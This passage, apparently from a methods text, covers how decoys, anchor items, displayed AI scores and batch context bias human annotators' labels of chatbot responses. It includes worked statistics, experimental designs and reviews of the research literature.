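| {A, B, decoy for B} | 66 | 116 | 18 | 0.57 | −0.56 |

Adding a third response gives annotators more to read, and tired readers may favour the clearer response. The counts would fit two equally strong decoys, each shifting the log-odds by 0.33 towards its target, plus a shift of 0.24 towards B whenever there is a third response. Comparing each decoy arm with the pair would combine these effects, so the decoy for A would appear to do almost nothing and the decoy for B a lot.

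Comparing the decoy arms with each other removes that shift, because both have three responses. The difference in log-odds is 0.09 − (−0.56) = 0.65. Its standard error comes from the four counts of A and B:

√(1/96 + 1/88 + 1/66 + 1/116) = 0.21.

The 95% interval runs from 0.23 to 1.07, so the odds of choosing A over B were between 1.3 and 2.9 times as high with A's decoy as with B's. If the same annotators judge many prompts, the interval should account for their repeated judgments. The comparison also adds the two decoys' effects, which makes them easier to detect.

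The pair is still worth including because the experimenter needs it to check regularity, the condition that adding an option doesn't increase an existing option's share. In the example, B's share rose from 50% to 58% when its decoy was added, but that increase is within the range of chance, so it doesn't establish a violation.

Shares are a poor substitute for odds in the main comparison because a decoy takes choices from the existing options. When A's decoy was added, it took 8% of the choices, and A's share fell from 50% to 48%.

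### Decoys in relevance judgments and search

*Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Eickhoff, 2018) tests several biases, and its decoy experiment is the closest to ordinary annotation. Crowd workers ranked three documents by relevance to a search topic. One was relevant and one was not. In the decoy condition, the third document resembled the irrelevant one but matched the topic less well. In the control condition, the third was another irrelevant document that resembled neither of the others. The experiment used 150 such sets from three document collections.

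Workers ranked the original irrelevant document first in 35% of cases with the decoy and 12% with the unrelated document. First places that went to the third document could explain only some of this gap. The relevant document won most often in both conditions, so it had at least 44% of first places with the unrelated document, and it had at most 65% with the decoy. The odds of the irrelevant document ranking first rather than the relevant one therefore rose from at most 0.27 to at least 0.54.

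That is a large effect, and the control condition is good because it also has three documents. It is less certain that dominance caused the effect. Eickhoff chose the decoys with BM25, a formula that scores how well a document's words match a query, and workers may not notice a difference in that score. Seeing two similar documents could also lead workers to think the topic was about the subject those documents share.

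Eickhoff also reports that labels from the decoy task matched expert labels 71% of the time, compared with 79% for a task designed to avoid bias. This gap is weaker evidence about decoys because the two tasks also differed in format. The decoy task asked for a ranking, while the other task showed one document at a time and asked for a yes or no.

In a later pilot, *Decoy Effect in Search Interaction* (2023), Nuo Chen and colleagues looked for decoys that had occurred by chance in search results. Chen, Liu and colleagues did the same in a larger analysis, *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024). A search result counted as having a decoy if a similar result, at least two grades less relevant, appeared within five positions of it. The controls were similar documents without a decoy. The regressions adjusted for the result's position, the task and the user.

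| Dataset | Effect of a decoy on the log-odds of a click | Click rate this implies, starting from the control group's rate | Effect on usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| THUIR2016 | 0.363 | 13.9% → 18.8% | 0.136 |
| THU-KDD | 0.217 | 20.7% → 24.5% | 0.156 |
| THUIR2018 | 0.879 | 17.5% → 33.8% | 0.358 |

The pilot describes the first coefficient, 0.363, as a 36.3% increase in the likelihood of a click. But a logistic coefficient is a change in log-odds, so 0.363 multiplies the odds of a click by 1.44.

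The usefulness scores are not really separate evidence from the clicks, because results that nobody clicked got a score of 0. Extra clicks therefore raise the average even if users find the documents no more useful. At the control group's average score per click, the extra clicks alone would add about 0.11, 0.14 and 0.22 points.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that users may have clicked more on documents with decoys simply because those documents were more relevant. A document can have a decoy only if it is at least two grades more relevant than something else on the page, which excludes the least relevant documents. The controls could be up to two grades less relevant than the documents they matched, and the regressions did not adjust for relevance. Planting the decoys at random would avoid this problem, since the same document would then appear both with and without one.

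### The dispute over attraction

Marketing researchers have reported attraction effects since 1982, mostly with products described by two numbers, such as a price and a quality rating. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 38 studies to test whether the effect holds for more realistic options. They found significant attraction in four of five cases when the options were only numbers, and in two of five when a picture or description accompanied the numbers. They found no significant attraction in another 27 studies, where people could see, taste or otherwise judge at least one quality without a number.

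One experiment varied only the format of the probabilities. People chose between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33, with or without a decoy offering a 28% chance of $30. When the probabilities were written as numerals, adding the decoy raised the share choosing the $33 gamble from 21% to 37%. When they were shown as shaded areas on a wheel, the share rose from 34% to 35%.

*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014) reports 91 attempts to produce the attraction effect with 23 kinds of product. Eleven produced reliable effects, fewer than the studies' statistical power would predict. With pictures or meaningful verbal descriptions, the effect appeared only as often as expected by chance.

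Many of the individual studies were small, so a count of significant results can miss a small effect that pooling might detect. Frederick and colleagues report shares for 19 studies of realistic options such as fruit, hotel rooms and jelly beans, with 4,634 choices in total. Weighted by sample size, the target's share fell from 50.7% to 45.9%, while the decoys took 6.7%. The log-odds of the target over its competitor fell by 0.06, with a standard error of about 0.06 if the arms were equal in size and the choices independent. An average attraction effect above 0.06 is therefore unlikely. In the gamble with numerals, the log-odds rose by 0.77.

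Decoys do not always produce attraction, even when the options are described numerically. Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou (2021), in *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect*, had each participant make a single choice between lotteries with three prizes and stated probabilities. The target's share was 66% without the decoy and 54% with it. This difference was not significant, but it was in the opposite direction to an attraction effect. Only 1% of participants chose the decoy.

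Showing options as pictures does not always prevent the attraction effect. Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016) describes crowdsourced experiments in which two of three tests with scatterplots found good evidence of attraction and the third was inconclusive. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* proposes that the kind of visual quality matters, because people can see the volume of a bottle as a magnitude, but not its colour. Rath and Marupudi (2025), in *Re-evaluating the Numerical-Perceptual Distinction in the Attraction Effect*, still describe the results with perceptual options as inconsistent.

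Chatbot responses seem closer to the realistic options than to the gambles, because annotators read them and form an impression of their accuracy and clarity. A company should therefore expect weak attraction or none, although Eickhoff's result with documents is a reason to test for it. Attraction may be more likely if the screen shows numerical quality ratings. Asking annotators to rate each response before choosing could have a similar effect, but the evidence is mixed. The decoy raised the target's share from 34% to 41% when Frederick and colleagues first asked people to rate the picture quality of televisions, but it did not raise the share when they first asked people to estimate the probabilities of gambles.

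Context effects can be present even when a test finds no attraction. In one of the 19 studies, adding "Duck Fart Spring Water" to a choice between two bottled waters significantly cut the share of the ordinary spring water from 70% to 52%, the opposite of attraction. Opposite effects on different prompts can also average out to zero. If a poor third response makes both A and B look better by the same amount, the choice between them stays the same even though their scores on a 5-point scale would rise. Decoys in a comparison set also don't measure carryover from the previous set.

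### The clone test

In a *clone test*, the experimenter adds a copy of B rather than a worse option. Suppose A wins 60% of the time against B alone. Under Luce's rule, A and B have strengths in the ratio 3 to 2, and the copy adds another 2. A's predicted share falls to 3/7, or 43%, although the copy offers annotators nothing new.

The psychologist Amos Tversky's model of *elimination by aspects* instead predicts that A keeps its 60%, while B and its copy share the other 40%. In this model, the chooser considers one feature at a time and drops every option that lacks it, until one remains. B and its copy have the same features, so they survive or drop out together.

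| | A | B | Copy of B | Odds of A over B | Odds of A over B and its copy together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the copy | 60% | 40% | – | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Luce's rule | 43% | 29% | 29% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Elimination by aspects | 60% | 20% | 20% | 3 | 1.5 |

When a copy of B is added to a choice between A and B, Luce's rule predicts that the log-odds of A against B stay the same, while the log-odds of A against the two copies combined fall by ln 2 (0.69). Elimination by aspects predicts that the log-odds of A against B rise by 0.69, while those of A against the two copies combined stay the same.

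This matters when a chatbot produces several nearly identical responses to a prompt. If annotators behave as in the last row and the company fits Luce's rule to their choices, it will conclude that A is three times as strong as B instead of 1.5 times.

With human annotators, Luce's rule can fail in this test even if context influenced nobody. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer accuracy and 40% always prefer clarity. The second group splits its votes between B and the copy, which gives exactly the numbers in the last row, although no annotator has changed their mind about A and B. Fixed tastes cannot violate regularity, because somebody who ranks B above A will not start choosing A when a third response is added. They cannot produce attraction either, as long as everybody recognises that the decoy is worse than its target.

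### Squared excess: subtracting the noise

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (October 2026) applied these ideas to a single commercial model, Jev, which takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and made 299,463 calls, mostly asking Jev to classify customer requests and news articles. For each text, A was the correct label and B was the wrong label that Jev had rated highest. The main analysis used 647 texts on which both labels had a real chance.

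The experiment measured how far L = ln(P(A)/P(B)) moves when a third label is added to the list. Jev gives slightly different answers to identical calls, so L moves a little even if the third label has no effect. Averaging the shifts over many texts would remove this noise, but it would also cancel real shifts in opposite directions. Squaring the shifts prevents this cancellation but makes noise look like an effect.

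Rajput and colleagues therefore measured every set of options twice and calculated the *squared excess*:

y = (ΔL)² − (n₃² + n₂²)/2.

ΔL is the difference in L between the three-option set and the two-option set. Each set is measured twice, and n₃ and n₂ are the differences between the two measurements of the larger and smaller sets, respectively. If the real shift is δ, the expected value of (ΔL)² is δ² plus the noise variances of the two sets. As with the same-context repeats, half the squared difference between two measurements of the same set estimates its noise variance, so subtracting n₃²/2 and n₂²/2 from (ΔL)² gives an estimate of δ².

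For example, if L goes from 0.40 to 0.75 and the repeats differ by 0.15 and 0.20, then y = 0.1225 − 0.0313 = 0.091, which corresponds to a shift of about 0.30. A single y can be negative by chance, so the analyst averages y over all texts before taking the square root.

The table shows the typical shifts calculated this way for the two main datasets, along with the ordinary average. The noise in the same comparisons was 0.15 to 0.17.

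| Added label | Typical shift in log-odds | Average shift towards the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated subject | 0.20–0.23 | 0.05 |
| Random label from the same dataset | 0.20–0.21 | 0.03 |
| Similar to the correct label | 0.26–0.31 | 0.01 |
| Similar to the wrong label | 0.24–0.32 | 0.10 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.43–0.52 | 0.36 |

In the third row, labels similar to the correct one typically moved the log-odds by about 0.3, but up on some texts and down on others, so the average effect was almost zero. Squaring was worthwhile because it kept these shifts from canceling. A shift of 0.3 turns a probability of 0.70 into roughly 0.63 or 0.76. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which got at most 0.1% of the probability, moved the odds between the other two labels.

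To check the method, Rajput and colleagues also tested a model that scores each option separately and should therefore satisfy independence. Its typical shift was only 0.01 to 0.03.

Adding a label similar to the wrong one moved the odds towards the correct label, which is a similarity effect. Rajput and colleagues therefore reject an attraction effect. But they chose the added labels for similarity, without checking that one label dominated them on two qualities, and they leave a proper test of dominance to future work.

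In the clone test, the correct label's probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas Luce's rule predicted a fall to about 0.49. The log-odds of A over B rose by 0.37, and the log-odds of A over B and its paraphrase together fell by 0.11. Rajput and colleagues call this result intermediate between the two theories. It looks closer to elimination by aspects if one allows for the paraphrase being an inexact copy. Unequal wording could explain why the paraphrase got only a third of the probability it shared with B, but under Luce's rule it could not explain why A lost so little.

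### Varying the whole set at random

Planted decoys test only the additions the experimenter thought of. A broader design starts with a pool of, say, ten responses to a prompt and draws a random comparison set for each annotator. Each response then appears with many different others, and the analyst can check whether the odds of annotators choosing one response over another depend on what else was in the set.

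A general test requires a very large number of choices because there are so many possible sets. Seshadri and Ugander prove that, in the worst case, the number of choices any test needs grows at least as fast as √d, where d is the sum of the sizes of all the sets under study. If the study covers every set of two or more responses from a pool of n, d = n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ − n.

| Responses in the pool | √d for all possible sets | √d for pairs and triples only |
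|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 7 |
| 10 | 71 | 21 |
| 20 | 3,238 | 62 |
| 30 | about 127,000 | 114 |

The formula leaves out a constant factor, so these figures show how the requirement grows but not how many choices a study needs. The requirement grows because independence can fail in a single set, and a test that must catch every possible failure has to examine every set. A company that only shows two or three responses at once can restrict the test to sets of those sizes.

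Older general tests do not avoid this problem. According to Seshadri and Ugander, the standard ones have often rejected independence in simulations when it was true and often failed to reject it when it was false, even with very large samples.

Luce estimated that precisely comparing the two ratios, even for one pair and one triple, would need thousands of choices. For an even split between A and B, detecting a shift of 0.1 in log-odds with 80% power takes about 6,300 choices of A or B in each arm. Detecting a shift of 0.5 takes about 250.

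Instead of testing for any possible failure, the analyst can fit a choice model with *context terms*. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, write the attractiveness of option j in set S as

u_j(S) = v_j + Σ v_j(k) + Σ v_j(k, l) + …

Here v_j is the option's own appeal, v_j(k) is the change when option k is present, and v_j(k, l) is the further change when k and l are both present. The probability of choosing j is proportional to exp(u_j(S)). If all the context terms are zero, the model reduces to Luce's rule. A positive v_A(k) for a decoy k that A dominates is an attraction effect, a negative v_A(k) for a similar option is a similarity effect, and a positive v_A(k, l) for two extremes on either side of A is a compromise effect.

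If only the terms for single options matter, adding a decoy k shifts the log-odds of A over B by v_A(k) − v_B(k). We can estimate this difference from choices, but not its two parts, so we cannot tell whether the decoy made A look better or B look worse.

A pool of 20 responses already has 380 terms of the form v_j(k), and the estimates can't be reused for the next prompt, which has different responses. *DeepHalo* addresses this by calculating the terms from features of the options, and by letting the analyst limit how many options can interact. An annotation team could use accuracy and clarity scores from a separate panel as the features. The team could then estimate, for instance, how much a slightly less accurate rival helps an accurate response, and apply the estimate to new prompts. The model would miss any context effect that depends on a quality the panel didn't score, such as tone.

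## Planting reference items and displayed scores as anchors

Researchers use the word "anchor" for several things. An experimenter can open a batch with a terrible response to test whether annotators label the ordinary responses after it more generously. She can put the same few responses in many batches and track their scores to learn whether annotators have become stricter over time. She can also display a score or a suggested label next to a response to test whether annotators copy what is displayed. The opening responses and tracked responses are *anchor items*, which annotators label like any other item, whereas they only read a displayed anchor.

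### Extreme items at the start of a batch

Suppose the company suspects that the first response in a batch sets the tone for the rest. The experimenter could test this as follows.

1. Using the separate panel's scores, she picks 12 middling responses as targets. She also picks ten excellent, ten middling and ten terrible responses as openers, so that the result doesn't depend on a single opener.
2. She randomly assigns each annotator to a high, neutral or low opening and draws one opener of that kind.
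3. Every annotator then labels the same 12 targets, in a separate random order.
4. She compares the targets' mean labels between the groups, leaving out the openers' own labels.

If the targets average 2.9 after an excellent opener, 3.2 after a middling one and 3.3 after a terrible one, then scores are 0.4 points lower after the excellent opener than after the terrible one, which is a contrast effect. Most of it comes from the excellent opener, which lowers scores by 0.3 points relative to the middling one, while the terrible opener raises them by only 0.1.

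An annotator's 12 labels are not independent, so the analysis should use one mean per annotator. If these means have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, detecting a difference of 0.2 between two groups with 80% power takes about 100 annotators per group. The experimenter should also compare the groups at each of the 12 positions. An effect that disappears after the first target is carryover from one item to the next, but if it appears on all 12 targets, the opening item has changed how annotators use the scale.

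### Threshold priming in relevance judgments

The experiment by Scholer and colleagues, in which highly relevant early documents lowered later labels, used a much longer opening of 20 documents. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (Sakai, Tao and Zeng, 2022) reports that the experiment covered three search topics and used openings of high, medium or low relevance, according to existing expert labels. The later documents were the same for every opening. Scholer and colleagues concluded that early documents shape people's idea of what counts as relevant, and that people can adjust this idea as they see more varied documents. Later researchers call the effect *threshold priming*. Twenty documents are a strong manipulation, and three topics are too few to show how much the effect varies between topics.

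The common targets improved on earlier experiments, which changed the order of the whole set. In 1988, Eisenberg and Barry gave people 15 document descriptions in increasing or decreasing order of relevance, to rate on a seven-point scale. People avoided extreme scores at the start, perhaps to save them for later, so they underrated the best documents when these came first. But this design can't separate the effect of a document's position from the effect of the documents before it, because both changed together. In 2004, Huang and Wang varied the number of documents in a similar experiment and found no order effect with 5 or 75 documents. They suspected that people judging 75 were too tired to judge carefully.

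Some annotation pipelines deliberately show good items first. Organisers of search evaluations may give assessors a prioritised list, which starts with the documents that many search systems ranked highly, or a shuffled one. Sakai and colleagues collected eight labels for each of 32,375 topic–document pairs, four with each kind of list. Agreement between assessors was practically the same for both kinds. However, when they used the labels to rank search systems, rankings from different kinds of list could differ considerably more than rankings from the same kind. Assessors with prioritised lists tended to favour the documents that many systems had ranked highly. Threshold priming could explain this, because assessors saw the less popular documents after good ones. But assessors may also have noticed the order and treated an early place as a sign of relevance, in which case the order worked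 like a displayed score.

In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave language models a similar test. Each prompt opened with four or eight passages that were either perfectly relevant or irrelevant, followed by the same four or eight target passages, which experts had graded 2 out of 3. In the shortest batches, all four models scored the targets lower after the relevant opening on most topics. In the longest batches, Llama 2 70B scored them higher after the relevant opening, while the other three models still scored them lower. These models are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

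In a follow-up, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested whether telling a model to imitate a certain personality reduces priming. They measured the absolute difference between the targets' mean scores after the two openings, which is risky. If context has no effect but chance makes the differences vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the absolute differences still average 0.16. The measure would also make a model that gave every passage the same score look unbiased, because its difference would be zero. It is safer to average the signed differences and check that the labels still follow the expert grades.

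### A single preceding document

Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, tested how one document influences the next. They took 400 queries from Bing and randomly chose three documents for each, two as anchors and one as the target. One group of professional assessors labelled only the targets, using "Bad", "Good" or "Perfect". Two other groups labelled one of the anchors before each target. The final label was the majority vote of three assessors.

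Assessors were more likely to label a target "Good" after a "Good" anchor, and "Perfect" after a "Perfect" one, than when they saw it without an anchor. They were less likely to label a target "Bad" after a "Bad" anchor. Labels therefore shifted toward relevant anchors (assimilation) and away from irrelevant ones (contrast). Shokouhi and colleagues suggest that a single document only makes people expect the next one to be similar, whereas 20 documents, as in the experiment by Scholer and colleagues, can change their overall expectations of relevance. An experimenter could test this by randomly assigning people to see 1, 5 or 20 opening documents.

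A weakness of the assimilation result is that Shokouhi and colleagues grouped the anchors by the labels assessors gave them, not by an independent measure of quality. An assessor who reads a query generously may call both documents "Perfect" even if neither influences the other. Differences in strictness can't explain the contrast after "Bad" anchors, because a strict assessor would tend to call both documents "Bad".

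However, the statistical evidence for that contrast is weaker than reported. The published p-values for "Bad" and "Perfect" anchors, 0.0028 and 0.0093, are correct for a test with one degree of freedom, but comparing three labels requires two, which raises them to 0.012 and 0.034.

### Measuring a shift with fixed items

Fixed anchor items let the company track the scale itself. Suppose it hides five of them in each batch of 20. Let Y_kb be the score of anchor k in batch b:

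Y_kb = q_k + δ_b + e_kb

q_k is the anchor's usual score, δ_b is the shift of the whole batch, and e_kb is noise. Averaging over the K anchors leaves the mean of the usual scores, plus δ_b, plus the mean of the noise. The estimated shift is therefore

δ̂_b = (mean anchor score in batch b) − (mean score of the same anchors over all batches).

The mean difference between the K anchors' scores in a batch and their usual scores has a standard error of s/√K, where s is the standard deviation of the K differences. This assumes that the usual scores come from enough batches that their error is negligible.

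Here are invented scores from one of Maria's batches.

| Anchor | Usual score | Score in this batch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2 | −1.0 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 4 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4 | −0.5 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 2.6 | −0.4 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 0.43, so the standard error is 0.43/√5 = 0.19. With only five anchors, the 95% interval runs from −0.93 to 0.13. Maria probably scored this batch strictly, but the interval includes zero, so she may not have.

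The company could add 0.4 points to every other score in the batch. Whether that helps depends on how much batches really vary. If the true shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the correction cuts the typical error from 0.3 to 0.19. If they have a standard deviation of only 0.1, it *raises* the error from 0.1 to 0.19. A better correction multiplies the estimate by

τ_b² / (τ_b² + SE²),

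where τ_b is the standard deviation of the true shifts and SE the standard error. With τ_b = 0.3, the factor is 0.71 and the company adds 0.28 points instead of 0.4.

Anchors are the same responses in every batch, so adjusting scores against them preserves real differences in quality between batches. Subtracting each batch's average from its scores would be simpler, but it would erase those differences.

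If every batch contains the same five anchors, an annotator will soon recognise them and repeat the old scores. The estimated shifts would then be close to zero even if the other labels had moved. With ten batches per annotator, a bank of 50 anchors avoids this because each annotator sees each anchor only once. The usual scores come from other annotators, so an annotator's average shift from those scores over all batches measures severity, and the deviations from that average measure changes between batches. An experimenter who has also randomised the neighbouring items can regress these deviations on the neighbours' quality.

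### Do anchors and targets move together?

The correction assumes that whatever moves the anchors' scores moves the other responses' scores by the same amount. This assumption can fail. In Cooper and Yamagishi's listening tests, narrowing the range lowered the scores of the weaker systems but hardly changed those of the best. If the best systems had served as anchors, the estimated shift would have been near zero.

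Anchors should cover the whole range of quality. The analyst can then regress the anchors' scores in a batch on their usual scores. A slope of 1 means that the scores have all shifted by the same amount, while a slope below 1 means that the annotator has used a narrower range of scores than usual. In Maria's batch the slope is 1.04 with a standard error of 0.20, so there is no sign of narrowing, though five anchors are too few to detect a moderate amount of it.

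Anchors also need to be the same kind of item as the targets. If annotators become stricter only about factual errors, the scores of anchors without factual errors won't change. One check is to leave out each anchor in turn and predict its score from the shift in the others. If these predictions are no more accurate than simply using the anchor's usual score, there is little reason to apply the same correction to the targets.

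### Anchors that change the batch they measure

Five anchors make up a quarter of a batch of 20, so they are a large part of the context. In a batch of superb answers, the annotator can use the bottom of the scale for a terrible anchor. Under range-frequency theory, merely good answers should then score higher than they would without the anchor. The anchors would reduce the context effect, and the company would underestimate its size in ordinary batches.

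To test this, the experimenter randomly assigns the same targets to batches with weak or strong neighbours, with or without anchors. In batches without anchors, ordinary responses of the same quality as the other neighbours fill the anchors' slots to keep every batch the same length. The table gives invented mean scores for the targets.

| | Weak neighbours | Strong neighbours | Context effect |
|---|---|---|---|
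| Without anchors | 3.6 | 3.0 | −0.6 |
| With anchors | 3.4 | 3.1 | −0.3 |

The anchors halve the context effect but barely change the targets' average score over both kinds of neighbours, which is 3.30 without anchors and 3.25 with them. The quantity to test is therefore the difference between the last two numbers in the table, 0.3 points. With 400 independent labels in each of the four cells and a standard deviation of 0.9 points, its standard error is 0.09.

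### Hidden references in audio and translation tests

Researchers add anchors to some tests to change how people use the scale. The main example is MUSHRA ("MUlti Stimulus test with Hidden Reference and Anchor"), a listening test that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, recommends for audio of intermediate quality (ITU, 2015).

The listener hears an original recording, labelled as the reference, and scores several processed versions from 0 to 100. The versions include an unlabelled copy of the original and at least two low-quality anchors. The anchors are typically copies of the original without frequencies above 3.5 or 7 kilohertz, which makes them sound muffled. Because every set contains something plainly worse, listeners are less likely to give a very low score for a small flaw. The anchors also keep the range of quality similar from one test to the next.

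The hidden copy of the original is a check on the listener. According to AudioLabs Erlangen's *Audio Content and Subjective Evaluation*, researchers discard the data of anyone who scores it below 90. But if a processed version sounds almost identical to the original, a careful listener may give that version 100 and the hidden original less, so the rule could exclude honest listeners.

This kind of anchor needs a standard way of damaging an item. Cooper and colleagues note that speech synthesis has no such anchors, so even tests modelled on MUSHRA give only relative scores. Chatbot responses seem to have the same problem. Deleting every fifth word would make a response worse, but by a different amount for each prompt, and annotators would recognise the damage as artificial. The company is better off using real responses with known reference scores.

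Each 100-item batch that Mathur and colleagues analysed contained 70 machine translations and 30 control items: 10 deliberately degraded versions of some of the machine translations, 10 human reference translations and 10 repeats. A good worker should score the references high, the repeats about the same both times, and the degraded versions below the originals. For workers whose scores were not plainly bad, a statistical test checked whether the gaps between repeats were smaller than the gaps between originals and degraded versions.

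These control items can identify careless workers, but they can't measure a shift in the scale. If a worker scores the whole batch five points too low, the original and its degraded version both lose five points and the gap stays the same. The control items also came from the translations in their own batch, so they don't provide common anchors for comparing batches. Adding the same few translations to every batch would solve this problem. And since every batch had the same mix, it's impossible to tell from the data whether the 20 degraded and reference translations changed the scores of the other 70.

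### When it makes sense to follow a displayed score

A company might display an AI system's score next to each response to save time. Because the scores contain information, a shift in labels towards them doesn't prove that annotators are biased.

Let x be the annotator's own impression of a response, which differs from its true quality by a random error with variance σ². Let a be the displayed score, with an independent error of variance υ². Without other information about the response, the most accurate combination of the two is

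(1 − w)x + wa, with w = σ² / (σ² + υ²).

If the annotator's typical error is 0.8 points and the AI system's is 0.6, then w = 0.64/(0.64 + 0.36) = 0.64. A sensible annotator would raise the label by 0.64 points for each additional point in the displayed score.

Following a displayed score can be sensible for each annotator but make a dataset of averaged labels less accurate. In this example, it cuts the typical error of a single label from 0.80 to 0.48 points. But if ten annotators see the same score, their labels share part of its error. The mean of their labels then has a typical error of 0.39 points, compared with 0.25 if they had never seen the score.

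### Randomly generated values

Comparing ordinary displayed scores with the resulting labels reveals little about influence, since both would be high for good responses even if nobody looked at the display. The experimenter can instead draw the displayed score D_ij at random for each item and annotator, and fit

Y_ij = a_i + s_j + θD_ij + e_ij.

a_i and s_j are as before, and θ is the number of points by which the label moves for each point of the displayed score. It is 0 if annotators ignore the display and 1 if they copy it. Because the score is random, it has no connection with the response's quality.

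Even so, θ can include reasonable trust. An annotator who believes that a random 5 came from an expert has a good reason to follow it. To isolate anchoring in the strict sense, the experimenter also randomises the explanation, telling one group that a computer drew the number at random and another that it came from an AI system. If θ is 0.08 in the first group and 0.35 in the second, 0.08 is the effect of a number that annotators know is meaningless, and the other 0.27 comes from their trust in the supposed source. A third group with no displayed score shows whether seeing any number changes the labels. The company should keep these labels out of its training data and tell annotators afterwards about the false scores.

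If the company needs the displayed scores to be useful, it can add a small random amount to the real AI scores, such as plus or minus half a point. The effect of this addition on the labels still measures how far annotators follow the displayed scores.

### A first guess and other people's votes

In Eickhoff's anchoring experiment, crowd workers produced the anchor themselves. They judged whether documents were relevant to a search topic, using 50 relevant and 50 irrelevant topic-document pairs from each of three collections. Workers first saw only the topic, the document's age and length, and a random number called the "k-Index", and had to guess whether the document was relevant. Then they saw its title and text and could change their answer.

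The first guesses were right 49% of the time, which is about chance. The revised answers were right 67% of the time, compared with 81% for a control group that saw everything at once. We would expect this accuracy if workers kept their first guess without reconsidering in about 44% of cases and judged as well as the control group in the rest.

Workers who saw the text first and the useless details second were as accurate as the control group, so the two-stage format doesn't reduce accuracy by itself. However, this check can't distinguish anchoring from laziness. A worker who skips the second screen keeps a blind guess if the text comes second, but an informed answer if it comes first. Requiring a completely new answer on the second screen and recording how long workers spend there would help separate the two explanations.

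Eickhoff also displayed invented vote counts, telling workers that from 0 to 10 of ten earlier workers had called a document relevant. The higher the number, the more often workers chose "relevant", whether or not the document was. Counts between 4 and 6 had little influence. High counts raised the share of "relevant" labels somewhat more than low counts reduced it. Because the counts were invented, the display must have caused the change, but workers had no reason to doubt the counts, so some of the change may have been reasonable trust.

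A second test, which showed true vote counts, is harder to explain this way. Accuracy fell from 80% without counts to 76% with them, apparently because workers followed early mistakes. Weighing additional information correctly should not make workers less accurate on average, so they must have given the votes too much weight or read the documents less carefully. In Eickhoff's larger comparison of task designs, covering 4,500 pairs, labels collected with true counts displayed matched the experts 69% of the time, ten percentage points less than in the task designed to avoid bias.

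### Checking suggestions from an AI system

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied suggested labels in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people. Participants looked at ten tables from company reports and checked a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves so that they could control the errors.

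The experiment varied three things independently. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, participants either did or did not have to enter the correct figure when they rejected a suggestion, and half of the participants could win a bonus for accuracy. The outcome was performance on the remaining seven tables, where everyone saw four wrong suggestions and three correct ones.

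The quality of the first three suggestions made no meaningful difference. The sample size is unlikely to explain this, since it was large enough to detect a gap of two percentage points in accuracy between other groups. But participants could lose trust in the AI system only if they noticed its mistakes. Across the study, they caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the annotation rules.

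Having to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion made people reject fewer suggestions. They accepted more wrong ones but also rejected fewer right ones. Accuracy was 68% with this requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics. The drop in rejections could easily be mistaken for anchoring, because labels stay closer to the suggestion when changing them takes more work. To measure anchoring, an experimenter should make accepting and rejecting equally laborious, for instance by having people type the figure even when they agree with it.

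People with a more favourable view of AI accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. This is only a correlation, and more than half of the participants had not taken the survey that measured their view of AI.

The experiment can't show how much the suggestions changed the labels. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group without suggestions, and everyone saw the same suggestions on the last seven tables. The first three tables offer a better comparison, because participants were randomly assigned to see either right or wrong suggestions for them. Among participants who had to enter corrections, the effect of the suggestion would be the share who ended up with the right figure after a right suggestion minus the share who did so after a wrong one. To extend this comparison to all ten tables, the experimenter would randomly assign each participant a right suggestion,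 a wrong one or none for each table.

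## Statistical models that divide label variance among response, annotator and context

Each design so far measures one effect at a time. A *variance components model* compares the sources of variance in labels by estimating how much of the total comes from each. The company can use these estimates to decide what to spend money on. If its scores are unreliable because annotators differ in severity, training may help. If the cause is the neighbouring responses, shuffling the batches separately for each annotator is cheaper.

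### Building the model term by term

The model extends the earlier sum for a single label, which consisted of the response's general standing q_i, the annotator's severity s_j, the annotator's stable taste for the response d_ij, a context shift and noise. It adds an overall mean μ, making the other terms deviations from it, and replaces the context shift with two terms.

Let c be an *arrangement*, a particular set of items in a particular order. The shared context term u_ic is the shift that arrangement c gives item i, whoever labels it. The annotator-by-context term h_jc is a shift in all the labels that annotator j gives in that arrangement, for instance because a weak opening irritates Maria but not her colleagues. The full model is

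Y_ijc = μ + q_i + s_j + d_ij + u_ic + h_jc + e_ijc.

If only one annotator reacts to one item in one arrangement, that reaction stays in the residual, together with momentary noise.

Statisticians call these terms *crossed random effects*. They are random because the model treats items, annotators and arrangements as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each term varies. They are crossed because each annotator labels many items and each item goes to many annotators. If the terms are independent, the total variance of the labels is the sum of the six variances.

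The model separates the terms by comparing labels that share some of them. Suppose the variance components are 0.50 for item, 0.15 for annotator, 0.15 for item by annotator, 0.05 for shared context, 0 for annotator by context and 0.15 for the residual. They add up to 1, so the covariance of two labels equals their correlation.

| Two labels with | Terms in common | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| The same item, but different annotators and arrangements | q | 0.50 |
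| The same item and arrangement, but different annotators | q, u | 0.55 |
| The same item and annotator, but different arrangements | q, s, d | 0.80 |
| The same annotator, but different items and batches | s | 0.15 |
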